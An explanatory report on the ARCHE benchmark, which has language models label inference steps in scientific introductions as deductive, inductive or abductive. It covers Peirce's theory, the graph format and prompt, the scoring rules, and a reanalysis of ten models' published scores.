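# Asking language models to label deductive, inductive and abductive steps: what it measures and how reliably

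## What does it mean to give an inference step a type?

A typed inference step is a move from a set of premises to a single conclusion, labelled with the kind of reasoning it uses. The usual labels are deduction, induction and abduction. Roughly, a deduction guarantees its conclusion, an induction extends a pattern beyond the observed cases, and an abduction proposes something that would explain an observation. The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce arrived at this division in the 1860s, and AI researchers have lately turned it into a test for large language models. In *ARCHE*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the introductions of 70 scientific papers and asked each model to lay out the reasoning as a network of labelled steps. What such a test can measure depends first on what the labels mean.

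### Premises, conclusions and steps

*Deductive and Inductive Arguments*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an argument as a set of statements, called premises, that serve as grounds for another statement, the conclusion. This definition covers anything from two lines to a whole book. An inference step is a single move within an argument, from some premises to one conclusion. The conclusion of one step can serve as a premise for the next.

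In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), Peirce gave a reason to think that long arguments can be divided into simple steps. He called an argument with three or more premises complex if a series of simple steps could have reached the same conclusion, and wrote that the complex inference "comes to the same thing in the end" as the series. People often leave out facts they take for granted, but Peirce still counted such a fact as a premise if the argument depends on it, because it bears on the conclusion in the same way whether or not anyone writes it down. Anyone who breaks a scientific paper into steps has to decide where one step stops and the next starts, and which unstated premises to write in.

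A reasoning graph shows statements as nodes, with arrows running from premises to conclusions. The discovery of Neptune, an example in Igor Douven's *Abduction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011), can be drawn as a small graph. At the start of the nineteenth century, astronomers knew of seven planets. Two premises, Newton's theory of gravitation and a description of those seven planets, imply that if there are no others, Uranus will keep to a certain orbit. The next step combines that conclusion with another premise, that Uranus was straying from the orbit. Newton's theory had succeeded for so long that its falsehood seemed a poor explanation, so the astronomers John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each concluded instead that there was an eighth planet.

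The first of the graph's two steps is a calculation, so its conclusion is true if its premises are. The second is a conjecture that happened to be right. An untyped graph shows only which statements depend on which, while a typed graph also records on the arrows that the first step is a deduction and the second an abduction.

### One bag of beans, three inferences

The standard illustration of the three types comes from Peirce's 1878 article *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, published in *Popular Science Monthly*. Peirce took three statements about a bag of beans and called them the rule, the case and the result. Any two of them can serve as premises for the third.

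| Type | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: every bean in this bag is white | Case: this handful came from this bag | Result: this handful is white |
| Induction | Case: this handful came from this bag | Result: this handful is white | Rule: every bean in this bag is white |
| Hypothesis (abduction) | Rule: every bean in this bag is white | Result: this handful is white | Case: this handful came from this bag |

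"Hypothesis" was Peirce's word at the time. He later coined "abduction", which is now the usual term.

The deduction applies a general rule to a particular case. In the induction, someone who does not know what the bag holds pulls out a handful of beans, finds them all white, and concludes that the rest are white too. For the hypothesis, Peirce imagined entering a room with several bags of different beans and a handful of white beans on the table. If he searches the bags and finds one that holds only white beans, he can fairly guess that the handful came from it.

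The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* uses letters to show how these rearrangements change the logic. The deduction runs from "all Ms are Ps" and "all Ss are Ms" to "all Ss are Ps", where M stands for being in the bag, P for being white and S for being in the handful. Swapping the conclusion with the first premise gives the induction, which runs from "all Ss are Ps" and "all Ss are Ms" to "all Ms are Ps", and so from a sample to the population behind it. Swapping the conclusion with the second premise gives the hypothesis, which runs from "all Ms are Ps" and "all Ss are Ps" to "all Ss are Ms". Neither new form is valid, because the bag may hold black beans that the handful missed, and the white handful may have come from some other bag. Swapping the two premises with each other changes nothing, so it doesn't produce a fourth type. Until about 1865 logicians had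 commonly recognised two classes of argument, the necessary and the probable. Working through these swaps led Peirce to split the probable class into induction and hypothesis.

The bean example makes induction and abduction look almost the same, but an example from the 1868 paper separates them better. Someone counts the letters in seven English texts and finds that e makes up about 11¼ per cent of each, t about 8½ per cent, and so on. The conclusion that any English text of some length will have nearly the same proportions is an induction. Now suppose a reader has a message in cipher but no key. Its most common character makes up about 11 per cent of the message, and the next about 8½ per cent. The reader replaces these with e and t, continues down the list, and finds that the remaining characters can be filled in so that the message makes sense. The conclusion that this is what the cipher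 means is a hypothesis. Both arguments use letter frequencies, but the induction concludes with more facts about frequencies, while the hypothesis concludes with what the characters stand for. In the 1878 article, Peirce made this the main difference between the two. Induction infers more of what someone has already observed, while hypothesis infers something unlike it, often something that nobody could observe directly.

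In his later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peirce treated the three types as phases of scientific method. Abduction is proposing a hypothesis, deduction is working out what else must be true if the hypothesis is, and induction is the whole process of testing those predictions. On that usage, searching for Neptune with a telescope is part of induction, even though nobody is generalising from a sample. Labels for single steps fit his earlier usage better, because he then classified arguments by their premises and conclusions rather than by their place in an investigation. Philosophers still dispute the borders between the types, but the central cases are clear enough to work with.

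### What counts as success

A deduction succeeds if it is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that an argument is valid if there is no logically possible situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. Validity has no degrees, and it does not require true premises. "All fish can fly; a trout is a fish; so a trout can fly" is valid. Logicians call a valid argument sound if its premises are true as well.

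Inductions vary in strength. One common notation is P[C | D] = r, which means that premise D supports conclusion C to degree r, from 0 to 1. A valid deduction has r = 1. In Douven's example of an induction, the premises are that 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French and that Louise is a Flemish college student. On those premises alone, it is reasonable to put the support for "Louise speaks both" at 0.96. The argument is strong, but Louise may still speak only Dutch.

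The phrase "on those premises alone" matters because new information can undermine a good induction. Peirce described a cholera patient, cold and with no perceptible pulse, whom a doctor bled copiously and who was up and about the next morning. Someone who knows nothing else can fairly infer that bleeding tends to cure cholera. The inference becomes worthless once that person learns that cholera patients often recover suddenly, and that the doctor had seen a hundred other trials of the remedy and kept quiet about them. By contrast, if the premises of a valid deduction are true, its conclusion is true whatever else anyone learns.

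An abductive step is judged by explanatory merit, the least exact of the three standards. The textbook rule, as Douven gives it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to take some evidence and a list of candidate explanations and infer that the best explanation on the list is true. "Best" usually means best on balance for simplicity, generality and fit with well-established theories, though Douven concedes that none of these virtues is well understood. Bas van Fraassen's well-known objection is that the winner may only be "the best of a bad lot", since people seldom think of every possible explanation. Whoever marks an abductive step as right or wrong has to think of the rival explanations unaided, because the premises in a reasoning graph give the observation and some background knowledge but rarely list the rivals.

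Peirce's later formula for abduction, unlike the modern rule, doesn't require comparing an explanation with its rivals. In the version reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, someone observes a surprising fact C, notes that C would be a matter of course if A were true, and concludes only that "there is reason to suspect that A is true". An abductive step whose author overlooked a better available explanation could therefore satisfy Peirce's formula but fail the modern rule. Peirce also held that abduction has its own kind of correctness, which can't be reduced to deductive validity or inductive strength. According to an article in The Commens Encyclopedia (2000), a reference work on Peirce, that claim is important for assessing scientific methods, but it is doubtful that he ever argued for it convincingly.

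Still, the same premises and conclusion can meet the standard for one type of inference and not for another. In another of Douven's examples, Tim and Harry have had a terrible row that ended their friendship. Someone then hears that the two were out jogging together this morning, and concludes that they are friends again. This fails as a deduction, because Tim and Harry might be former business partners who were settling money matters while they jogged and have no intention of making up. It is weak as an induction, because nobody has useful statistics on rows, friendship and jogging. It is respectable as an abduction, because a reconciliation would explain the jogging better than anything else that comes to mind.

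So the label determines which question a checker should ask about the step. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the distinction between deduction and induction is thought important because people need it to apply the right standard to an argument. Matthew Knachel writes in LibreTexts' *Inductive Logics* that every inductive argument is technically invalid, "but that's not a fair evaluation", because such arguments aren't meant to guarantee their conclusions. A label can also make a checker too lenient. "Every bean in this bag is white; this handful is white; so it came from this bag" is a fallacy that logic teachers warn about early, but a checker who reads it as an abduction may accept it as a reasonable guess.

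### Where the label goes

Researchers mostly test language models with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. A benchmark can label reasoning types at three levels. One label may cover a whole dataset. EntailmentBank, an earlier benchmark that Li and colleagues discuss, has models build trees of deductive steps, so a model never has to decide what kind of inference it is making. A label may instead cover a whole problem, as when a researcher marks one question as calling for induction and the next as calling for abduction. The Neptune problem would then presumably be labeled abductive, and the label would not reflect the calculation of Uranus's orbit. Or each step may have its own label, as in the two-step graph above, and this is the kind of labeling this report covers.

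Typing inference steps requires more of a model than ordinary chain of thought, in which it writes out intermediate steps on the way to an answer. Li and colleagues call the product of chain of thought "an untyped narrative". It may contain good inferences, but the model need not mark where each one begins and ends, or whether it is offering a proof or a guess. A model that types its steps must specify both. Many steps then need checking, often by a model judge, meaning a language model that decides whether another model's step is correct. In ARCHE, three model judges vote on each step.

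The idea that three labels might be enough comes from Peirce's 1868 paper, where he asserted that all valid reasoning is deductive, inductive or hypothetic, or some combination of these. Li and colleagues quote the sentence at the head of their paper and at the start of their instructions to the models. Peirce's claim covers valid reasoning, in a broad sense that includes good inductions and good guesses, so it gives no direct help with a bad step. It also allows for combinations. Peirce thought, for instance, that an argument from analogy has something of both induction and hypothesis in it, and that an analyst could break it down into a deduction together with one or the other. An argument like that has no single type until someone breaks it down. ARCHE therefore tells the model to do this itself, and to add intermediate statements wherever a single inference is not enough.

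## How does a benchmark make a model produce a typed graph?

In Li and colleagues' Latent Reasoning Chain Extraction (ARCHE) task, a model receives a scientific text that another model has cut into small statements, together with six permitted labels and some rules for combining them. The model writes a graph, and a script checks the graph's form. If the script finds a defect, the model gets a second attempt. Li and colleagues call the finished graph a Reasoning Logic Tree (RLT).

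### The text and its viewpoints

The 70 papers appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025, 35 in the biological sciences and 35 in the physical sciences. Li and colleagues use only the introductions, because that is where a paper typically presents its central hypothesis or contribution. They acknowledge that omitting the methods and results may understate how well a model can reason across a whole study. The average introduction has 31 sentences and cites 27 other works.

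Before the test, OpenAI's GPT-4o, itself one of the ten models tested, breaks each introduction into "viewpoints". The term comes from *GraphEval* (Feng, Sun and You, 2025), where it means an independent unit such as an idea, an argument or a fact. One introduction describes MOFs (metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous materials) as cage-like structures "containing metal nodes and organic ligands connected in infinite arrays". GPT-4o turned this into four viewpoints: MOFs are cage-like structures, they contain metal nodes, they contain organic ligands, and they "are connected in infinite arrays". The last is slightly wrong, because the nodes and ligands are connected, not the MOFs. The model under test receives errors like this in its input, but it also receives the full text and could detect them.

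GPT-4o treats the abstracts of the cited works in the same way. These abstracts supply 33,321 of the benchmark's 38,739 viewpoints, and the introductions supply the rest. Each paper has about 550 viewpoints on average, but a graph of a dozen steps with two premises each uses at most 24 premises, so much of the task is choosing which viewpoints to leave out.

### Where each statement comes from

The model writes its graph in DOT, a plain-text language for describing graphs. Each node has a name and a label, and the label starts with three numbers that give the source of the statement.

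| Code | Source of the statement |
|---|---|
| (4,0,0) | The fourth sentence of the introduction |
| (4,2,0) | The second viewpoint in that sentence |
| (4,2,7) | The seventh viewpoint from the second work that the sentence cites |
| (0,0,0) | The model itself |

Statements with the code (0,0,0) are either premises taken for granted in the paper or intermediate conclusions that link one step to the next. Only the arrows show which is which.

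After the code, the model restates the source in a form that suits the reasoning, and this can change the claim. *Ternary molecular switching in a single-crystal optical actuator with correlated crystal strain* (Cole, Gosztola and colleagues, 2025) describes a ruthenium compound whose crystals crack under light and recover on warming. Li and colleagues print a graph of its introduction as a "better" example. In the sixth sentence, Cole and colleagues explain that complexes of metals such as ruthenium are interesting because a transfer of charge inside them makes them absorb a broad band of light, while they stay thermally stable. In the graph, this becomes a conditional, which is a fair paraphrase: if a complex contains ruthenium with that charge transfer, it will absorb broadly and remain stable. According to another node, three experimental techniques "collectively guarantee" the findings,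 but Cole and colleagues only list the techniques they used.

Each of the two nodes has a plausible code for its source. As Su, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *PEARL*, a later project on repairing ARCHE graphs, the code points to a place in the paper but doesn't prove that the source supports the node. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by having their scoring software use the code to fetch the original text, falling back on the model's wording only when necessary. The software can't fetch the original for a (0,0,0) statement because none exists.

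### Six premise roles

Each arrow carries one of six labels, which gives both the type of inference and the part that the premise plays in it.

| Type | Premise role | What the premise states |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | deduction-rule | A general principle, law or established rule |
| Deduction | deduction-case | A specific instance that falls under the rule |
| Induction | induction-common | A pattern common to several cases |
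| Induction | induction-case | A specific observation |
| Abduction | abduction-phenomenon | An observation that needs explaining |
| Abduction | abduction-knowledge | Existing knowledge or a known mechanism |

Because the labels are on the arrows, a statement can have different roles in different steps. For example, the conclusion of an induction can be the rule in a deduction.

The two deductive roles match the rule and the case in Peirce's bean example. "Induction-common" fits the example less well, because there the general pattern about the beans was the conclusion of the induction, not one of its premises. *LECTOR* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the six labels in a system that writes introductions, defines "abduction-knowledge" slightly differently, as background knowledge that offers the best explanation for the phenomenon. The premise then already contains the explanation,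 whereas under the original definition it may only help a reader reach it.

The pairing rule requires every conclusion to have a complete set of premises from a single type. A deduction needs a rule and a case, an induction needs a common pattern and a case, and an abduction needs a phenomenon and some knowledge. A step that pairs a deduction-case with abduction-knowledge, or uses an invented label such as "deduction-knowledge", is a format error and counts as wrong in the accuracy score without any judge checking its logic.

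Three more rules apply to the graph as a whole:

- Exactly one node, the root, has no outgoing arrow. It states the paper's research idea.
- Every other node must lead to the root, directly or through further steps, so there are no loose nodes.
- The arrows must not form a cycle, because a statement in a cycle would be among its own grounds.

An RLT need not be a strict tree, since one statement may support several conclusions. Scientists like to have two independent arguments for the same conclusion, but an RLT can't show this directly because the pairing rule gives each conclusion only one set of premises. A model that finds two such arguments has to drop one, or give each its own intermediate conclusion and then find a typed step that joins them.

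### A small graph with one mistake

Suppose a short introduction reports that tadpoles are disappearing from ponds beside roads. The graph below is invented, and its last step is malformed.

| Premises | Roles | Conclusion | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) Tadpole numbers fell in all eight roadside ponds in the survey. (2,1,0) All eight ponds take in road salt. | induction-case; induction-common | Tadpole numbers fall in ponds that take in road salt. | Valid induction |
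| Tadpole numbers fall in ponds that take in road salt. (3,1,4) Tadpole numbers fall where food is scarce. | abduction-phenomenon; abduction-knowledge | Food is scarce in ponds that take in road salt. | Valid abduction |
| (0,0,0) If food is scarce in a pond, extra food will raise tadpole numbers there. Food is scarce in ponds that take in road salt. | deduction-rule; deduction-case | Extra food will raise tadpole numbers in these ponds. | Valid deduction |
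| (0,0,0) If extra food will raise tadpole numbers in a pond, feeding is a way to restore its frogs. Extra food will raise tadpole numbers in these ponds. | abduction-knowledge; deduction-case | Feeding is a way to restore the frogs in these ponds. | Format error |

In DOT, the induction looks like this:

```
n1 [label="(1,0,0) Tadpole numbers fell in all eight roadside ponds in the survey."];
n2 [label="(2,1,0) All eight ponds take in road salt."];
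n3 [label="(0,0,0) Tadpole numbers fall in ponds that take in road salt."];
n1 -> n3 [label="induction-case"];
n2 -> n3 [label="induction-common"];
```

The conclusion of the last step follows from its premises, but the step fails automatically because it has the label "abduction-knowledge" where a well-formed deduction needs "deduction-rule". The abduction is the weakest inference in the graph, since the salt might be poisoning the tadpoles directly, but it goes forward to the judges because its labels match.

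### What is wrong with the "bad" example

Li and colleagues also print a graph that they call bad. It starts from the introduction of *Solar-driven selective conversion of millimolar dissolved carbon to fuels* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a paper on photoelectrochemical devices, which use sunlight to turn carbon dissolved in seawater into fuel. Eight of the graph's 14 nodes are conclusions, but only one of the eight has a proper pair of premises.

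| Conclusion | Roles of its premises | Missing role |
|---|---|---|
| If capturing carbon from the air is costly, alternatives are needed (node 3) | One deduction-rule | deduction-case |
| Capturing carbon from the air is costly (node 4) | One deduction-case | deduction-rule |
| Alternatives are needed (node 14) | One deduction-rule, one deduction-case | None |
| Seawater is rich in bicarbonate and absorbs carbon (node 7) | Two induction-case | induction-common |
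| Seawater has potential for large-scale carbon capture (node 8) | One induction-common | induction-case |
| The devices can run on sunlight, currents and tides (node 11) | Two abduction-phenomenon | abduction-knowledge |
| The devices suit sustainable carbon conversion (node 12) | One abduction-knowledge | abduction-phenomenon |
| Developing the devices for seawater is a viable research direction (node 13) | Three deduction-case | deduction-rule |

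Some of these conclusions are barely inferences. Node 4, for example, repeats its supporting statement almost word for word. The model included the right parts for the induction but split them over two steps. It used two observations about seawater to support a summary of both, then used the summary alone to support the claim about carbon capture. The abduction about the devices has the same fault.

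The final conclusion rests on three cases: alternatives are needed, seawater has potential, and the devices are suitable. The graph has no rule explaining why these together make a research direction viable. Because a deduction can have only one case, the model could add a nested rule such as "if alternatives are needed, then if seawater has potential, then if the devices are suitable, developing them is viable". Three successive deductions could then each satisfy one condition. All three would be valid, and any doubt about the argument would be about the added rule.

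Even with correct labels, the graph would not be a good account of the paper. It draws on only the first six sentences of the introduction, and its final node is a recommendation to develop a kind of device that already exists. The graph omits Liu and colleagues' later explanation of why such devices work poorly in still water, where hardly any dissolved carbon dioxide remains near the electrode that is supposed to convert it. It also omits their idea of making the seawater flow, so that it carries carbon dioxide from the electrode that releases it to the one that uses it.

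### The check and the second attempt

The bad example also shows that the pairing rule matters most. The graph has a single root, no disconnected nodes, no cycles and only permitted labels, so it would pass every check that Li and colleagues give as an example in their main text. The pairing rule, which they add in the appendix, catches it.

When the script finds a defect, the same model receives a repair request that lists the problems and includes the model's first graph, the format rules, and the introduction with its viewpoints. The model has to return a corrected graph and keep the content of the reasoning. Su and colleagues mention that raw output can contain broken DOT code, stray prose, renamed labels, arrows with a missing end, and graphs with several roots.

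Across all ten models, 469 of 700 first attempts (67 per cent) triggered a repair request. The rate ranged from 52.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 82.9 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Li and colleagues treat a low rate as a sign of better first drafts, but the measure is coarse, because one wrong label in a long graph counts the same as seven unpaired conclusions. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate but came second from last on both of ARCHE's scores.

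The repair stage doesn't remove every format error, and the remaining ones lower the accuracy score. Li and colleagues report that such errors stayed common even after they reworded the prompt several times. They conclude that the models fail to grasp the structural constraints of the three types. That may partly explain the errors, but the prompt also leaves a good deal unexplained.

### The prompt as printed

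After the quotation from Peirce, the prompt instructs the model to state the paper's core research idea and the reasoning that leads to it. It also gives the source codes, the six labels and the pairing rule, but no example of a finished graph.

The printed prompt gives a template only for deductive steps. The rule should read "If xxxx, then yyyy", the case should state that there is currently xxxx, and the conclusion should combine the two and end with "so yyyy". The prompt also omits the paper's definitions of the six roles, so a model has to infer what an "induction-common" premise is from the name alone. The repair request briefly explains that inductive steps go from cases to a rule and abductive steps go from a phenomenon and some knowledge to a hypothesis, but a model receives this request only if its first graph fails the check. In the bad example, the only well-formed step is a deduction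 that follows the template almost exactly. This is what one would expect if the template helped, but a single graph can't show that it did.

The template also makes it easy for a model to reach almost any conclusion validly, by adding a rule of its own such as "if these premises, then this conclusion". Li and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring that unstated background appear as "callable background knowledge" and never directly as a conclusion. They give no test for telling the two apart, and a conditional that fits only the case at hand could count as either.

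Another instruction reads "the more nodes there are, the higher the score will be". But the accuracy score is the share of attempted steps that are correct, so extra steps raise it only if they are correct more often than the rest. Extra nodes can raise the other score, which measures how many of the paper's key terms the graph captures. A model that follows this instruction may therefore pad its graph and lose accuracy. Xiao and colleagues kept the sentence in their version of the prompt but added a limit of 50 nodes. They also dropped the source codes and the template for deduction.

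The prompt also sets a high target for coverage of the original sentences. The printed line breaks off at "aim for at least 70", which presumably means 70 per cent, or about 22 sentences of an average introduction. A graph that starts from 22 statements, combines two at each step and uses each statement once needs 21 steps to reach a single root. Nine of the ten models averaged between 8 and 13 steps. Even the "better" example misses the target. Its 13 steps all have correct pairs, but its printed labels cite only 14 sentences of an introduction that has at least 24.

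The reasoning is supposed to stop at the research idea and need not discuss results, but introductions often announce them. In the "better" example, the observation that the new crystal cracks under light is a premise for proposing that crystal as a light-driven device. The graph shows how Cole and colleagues argued for their crystal after studying it, which may differ from the reasoning that led them to make it.

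Finally, the prompt and the script have different rules for induction. The prompt requires that "exactly two edges" lead to every conclusion, while the script accepts one common pattern with any number of cases. A model that follows the prompt must combine its evidence into one case, as the tadpole graph does with its eight ponds. A model that draws a separate arrow from each pond breaks the instruction but passes the check, and its graph shows more clearly how much evidence the induction has. Similarly, if the two observations in the seawater graph pointed directly to the claim about carbon capture, alongside the summary, that claim would have two cases and a common pattern. The script would accept this as a well-formed induction, although the prompt forbids it.

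## How are typed graphs scored, and how did models do?

Li and colleagues give each graph two scores. Reasoning Edge Accuracy (REA) is the share of its steps that are correct, and Entity Coverage (EC) is the share of the paper's core scientific terms it captures. In 2025 the ten models averaged 28.3 per cent on REA and 51.4 per cent on EC. A low REA can come from bad inferences or from sound inferences with the wrong labels, and the published tables allow a rough estimate of how much each contributes.

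### Scoring the tadpole graph

The formula for REA is simple:

REA = correct steps ÷ attempted steps

Any set of premises with arrows to the same conclusion counts as an attempted step. A step is correct if its labels obey the pairing rule and at least two of the three model judges mark the conclusion as following from the premises. Format errors and rejected inferences lower the score equally, because both still count as attempted steps.

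The tadpole graph has four attempted steps. The last is a format error, so the graph can't score more than 75 per cent. If the judges accept the induction and the deduction but reject the doubtful abduction, two of the four steps are correct and REA is 50 per cent.

The formula for EC is just as short:

EC = core entities covered ÷ all core entities

OpenAI's o3 model makes the list of core entities by reading the introduction, writing down the paper's core idea and picking out the concepts, methods and phenomena in that idea. The list usually has eight to ten entries, so each missed entry lowers the score by at least 10 points. For the tadpole paper, suppose the core idea is that extra food would raise tadpole numbers in roadside ponds that take in road salt, and so restore the ponds' frogs. A short list would be food, tadpoles, roadside ponds, road salt and frogs.

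Li and colleagues define "covered" in two ways. In the main text, an entity is covered if it appears in a node of a correct step. In the appendix, it is covered if it appears anywhere in the main connected part of the graph. Only the malformed last step mentions frogs, so EC is four out of five by the first definition and five out of five by the second. The gap widens as the judges reject more steps.

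| Steps that the judges accept | REA | EC, correct steps only | EC, connected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, abduction, deduction | 75% | 80% | 100% |
| Induction, deduction | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Induction | 25% | 60% | 100% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The main-text definition ties EC to REA. A graph with no correct steps gets zero on both, and rejecting a step can also exclude its terms from EC. The appendix definition removes this dependence by counting terms in the connected part of the graph, whether or not the steps are correct. Every node is supposed to lead to the root, so in a graph that follows the rules, the connected part is the whole graph. A graph of absurd inferences can therefore score 100 per cent on EC if it mentions the right terms.

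The main text and the appendix also give different matching rules. The main text describes a string comparison that ignores capitalization, while the appendix describes a "flexible containment criterion", which would presumably let "road salt" match "road salt runoff". According to the appendix, the software also searches the original text that each source code refers to, so a node that cites a whole sentence gets credit for every core term in that sentence, including terms the inference doesn't use.

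It is hard to tell from the results which definition Li and colleagues used. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 attempted about the same number of steps per graph (8.1 and 8.9) and got about the same number right (2.2 and 1.9), but their EC scores are 53.1 and 28.7 per cent. Neither definition would produce a gap that large.

### The results for ten models

The ten models include two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of them with "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Grok comes from xAI and Doubao from ByteDance. Newer models have replaced all ten, so the scores show how models performed in 2025. However, five later models still averaged only 33.9 per cent on REA before Su and colleagues repaired the logic of their graphs. The last column below is the average number of correct steps divided by the average number attempted.

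| Model | REA | EC | Steps attempted | Steps correct | Correct ÷ attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 41.4% | 54.1% | 13.2 | 5.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 56.7% | 12.4 | 5.8 | 47% |
| o3 | 35.6% | 60.5% | 11.7 | 4.9 | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 33.1% | 53.8% | 11.0 | 4.0 | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.8% | 53.1% | 8.1 | 2.2 | 27% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 28.2% | 55.3% | 8.6 | 2.5 | 29% |
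| Claude Opus 4 | 24.2% | 69.7% | 11.0 | 3.3 | 30% |
| Grok 4 | 22.2% | 61.7% | 20.1 | 4.9 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.1% | 28.7% | 8.9 | 1.9 | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 15.8% | 24.3% | 9.2 | 1.2 | 13% |

Grok 4 and o3 each averaged 4.9 correct steps, but Grok 4 attempted 20.1 steps and o3 only 11.7. The extra eight steps lowered Grok 4's REA and gave it almost no advantage in coverage. Telling models in the prompt that more nodes mean a higher score risks this result.

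Li and colleagues see a trade-off in these figures, writing that models with high coverage tend to have low accuracy and that the best models lie along a smooth curve that marks "an apparent boundary". The evidence for this is thin. Across all ten models the two scores rise together, with a correlation of about +0.5, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did badly on both. Without those two, the correlation is about −0.5, on eight data points. As for the curve, four models (Claude Opus 4, o3 and the two Geminis) are unbeaten, meaning that no other model did better on both scores. Unbeaten models always form a downward slope, whatever the reason for their scores, because a model that did worse than another on both would not be unbeaten.

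There could still be a real trade-off if models cover more of a paper's terms by adding weaker steps. But Claude Opus 4, which had the highest coverage, attempted fewer steps than o3 or either Gemini model. Having one model write both short and long graphs of the same papers would test this better.

### Figures that don't fit together

If REA pools all of a model's steps, it should equal the last column of the table, but it often doesn't. That column shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro got 47 per cent of its steps right, while its reported REA is 39.5. Li and colleagues may have calculated REA for each paper and then averaged the results, which gives a short graph as much weight as a long one. Pooling the steps would change the top of the ranking, putting Gemini 2.5 Pro first and its thinking version third.

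A bigger problem is that Doubao's overall REA doesn't match its scores on the two halves of the dataset. It scored 22.6 per cent on the physical sciences and 46.2 per cent on the biological sciences. With 35 papers in each half, the overall figure should be 34.4 per cent, but Li and colleagues report 28.2. They also report 35.6 per cent for o3, whose scores of 32.3 and 44.3 per cent should average 38.3.

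Unequal numbers of graphs would explain both. Weighting Doubao's scores by 35 physical-science graphs and 11 biology graphs gives an overall REA of 28.2 per cent and also reproduces its overall EC. For o3, weights of 35 and 13 reproduce both scores to within rounding. So about two thirds of the biology graphs from these two models may have gone missing before scoring. Li and colleagues mention no missing graphs, and their repair statistics cover all 70 papers for every model, so any loss probably happened after the repair step. If this is right, Doubao's 46.2 per cent in biology, the best REA of any model in either half of the benchmark, comes from about 11 papers.

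Li and colleagues make a smaller slip with Claude Sonnet 4. In the text they report its abduction score as 63.7 per cent, but their table gives that as its induction score and 62.0 as its abduction score.

### Taking format errors out

Li and colleagues also report accuracy by type for the steps that passed the format check. These figures are much higher than REA, and the models rank differently. Grok 3 is fourth on REA but first on all three types by a wide margin. GPT-4o is last on REA but second on deduction.

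REA is the share of attempted steps that are well formed multiplied by the share of well-formed steps that the judges accept. Dividing REA by the second share gives an estimate of the first. Li and colleagues don't report how many steps of each type a model produced, so the second share, the model's overall accuracy on well-formed steps, could lie anywhere between its accuracy on its worst type and on its best. The estimate for each model is therefore a range.

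| Model | Abductive | Deductive | Inductive | Estimated share of steps well formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 72.5% | 56.9% | 55.5% | 57–75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.3% | 59.5% | 56.7% | 66–70% |
| o3 | 57.4% | 40.0% | 42.2% | 62–89% |
| Grok 3 | 87.1% | 74.0% | 77.9% | 38–45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.0% | 50.0% | 63.7% | 45–58% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 54.1% | 46.9% | 48.0% | 52–60% |
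| Claude Opus 4 | 58.9% | 42.4% | 57.1% | 41–57% |
| Grok 4 | 58.3% | 36.6% | 40.0% | 38–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8% | 40.6% | 59.0% | 34–50% |
| GPT-4o | 56.9% | 63.4% | 59.3% | 25–28% |

The estimates assume that both sets of figures come from the same graphs and are averaged in the same way, which is doubtful given the mismatches above. Using the pooled ratio instead of REA lowers GPT-4o to 21–23 per cent and raises Grok 3 to 42–49 per cent and o3 to at least 73 per cent, but doesn't change the order of the three models.

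Grok 3 and o3 have similar REA scores for nearly opposite reasons. On these estimates, 55 to 62 per cent of Grok 3's steps were format errors, and the judges rejected only another 5 to 12 per cent. For o3, 11 to 38 per cent were format errors and the judges rejected 26 to 53 per cent. Someone who wanted a model to find good arguments in papers, and had software to tidy up the labels afterwards, would probably prefer Grok 3, even though o3 has the higher REA score.

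The accuracy figures cover only the steps that passed the format check, which may be the easy ones, so they don't measure reasoning ability alone. For GPT-4o, about two steps per graph passed, or some 140 in all. If these divide evenly among the three types, each of its percentages has a margin of error of about 14 points, so its second place on deduction may be luck.

Nine of the ten models scored lower on deduction than on abduction. This does not necessarily mean they are worse at deducing, because the standard for a deduction is stricter. The judges also make mistakes, though Li and colleagues put their joint accuracy above 88 per cent.

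### Do format errors show a failure to understand inference?

Li and colleagues think the errors reflect poor reasoning, because they persisted across several rewordings of the prompt. They also see it as a strength of the benchmark that GPT-4o's many malformed steps lower its score, because this separates valid reasoning from fluent writing. A sceptic would reply that the models understood the inferences well enough and made errors because the notation was unfamiliar.

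Some of the errors look like more than notation mistakes. The final step of the seawater graph had three cases and no rule connecting them, and GPT-4o often mixed types within a step.

Writing in DOT, the graph language ARCHE uses, doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, asked five models questions about cause and effect, and in one condition each model had to draw a causal graph in DOT first. Software could read the graph in every response from four of the models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then a very old model, and in 104 of 105 responses from the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But those graphs had no inference types, source codes or pairing rule, so the result shows only that the models could handle DOT's syntax.

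The pairing rule is stricter than logic requires. "This pond has frogs and newts, so it has frogs" is a valid deduction from one premise, but ARCHE would reject it. A valid deduction can also have five premises. The label names can also cause errors. Many deductions use existing knowledge, so a model may easily label a deduction's rule "abduction-knowledge", as in the last step of the tadpole graph. Renaming a label is an even more trivial error, and Su and colleagues' software restores the standard names before any judge evaluates the graph.

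GPT-4o's results also count somewhat against the claim that it doesn't understand the types. When it got the labels right, the judges accepted 57 to 63 per cent of its steps, about the same share as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correctly labelled steps may be easy ones, but a model with no idea what a deduction is should struggle with those too.

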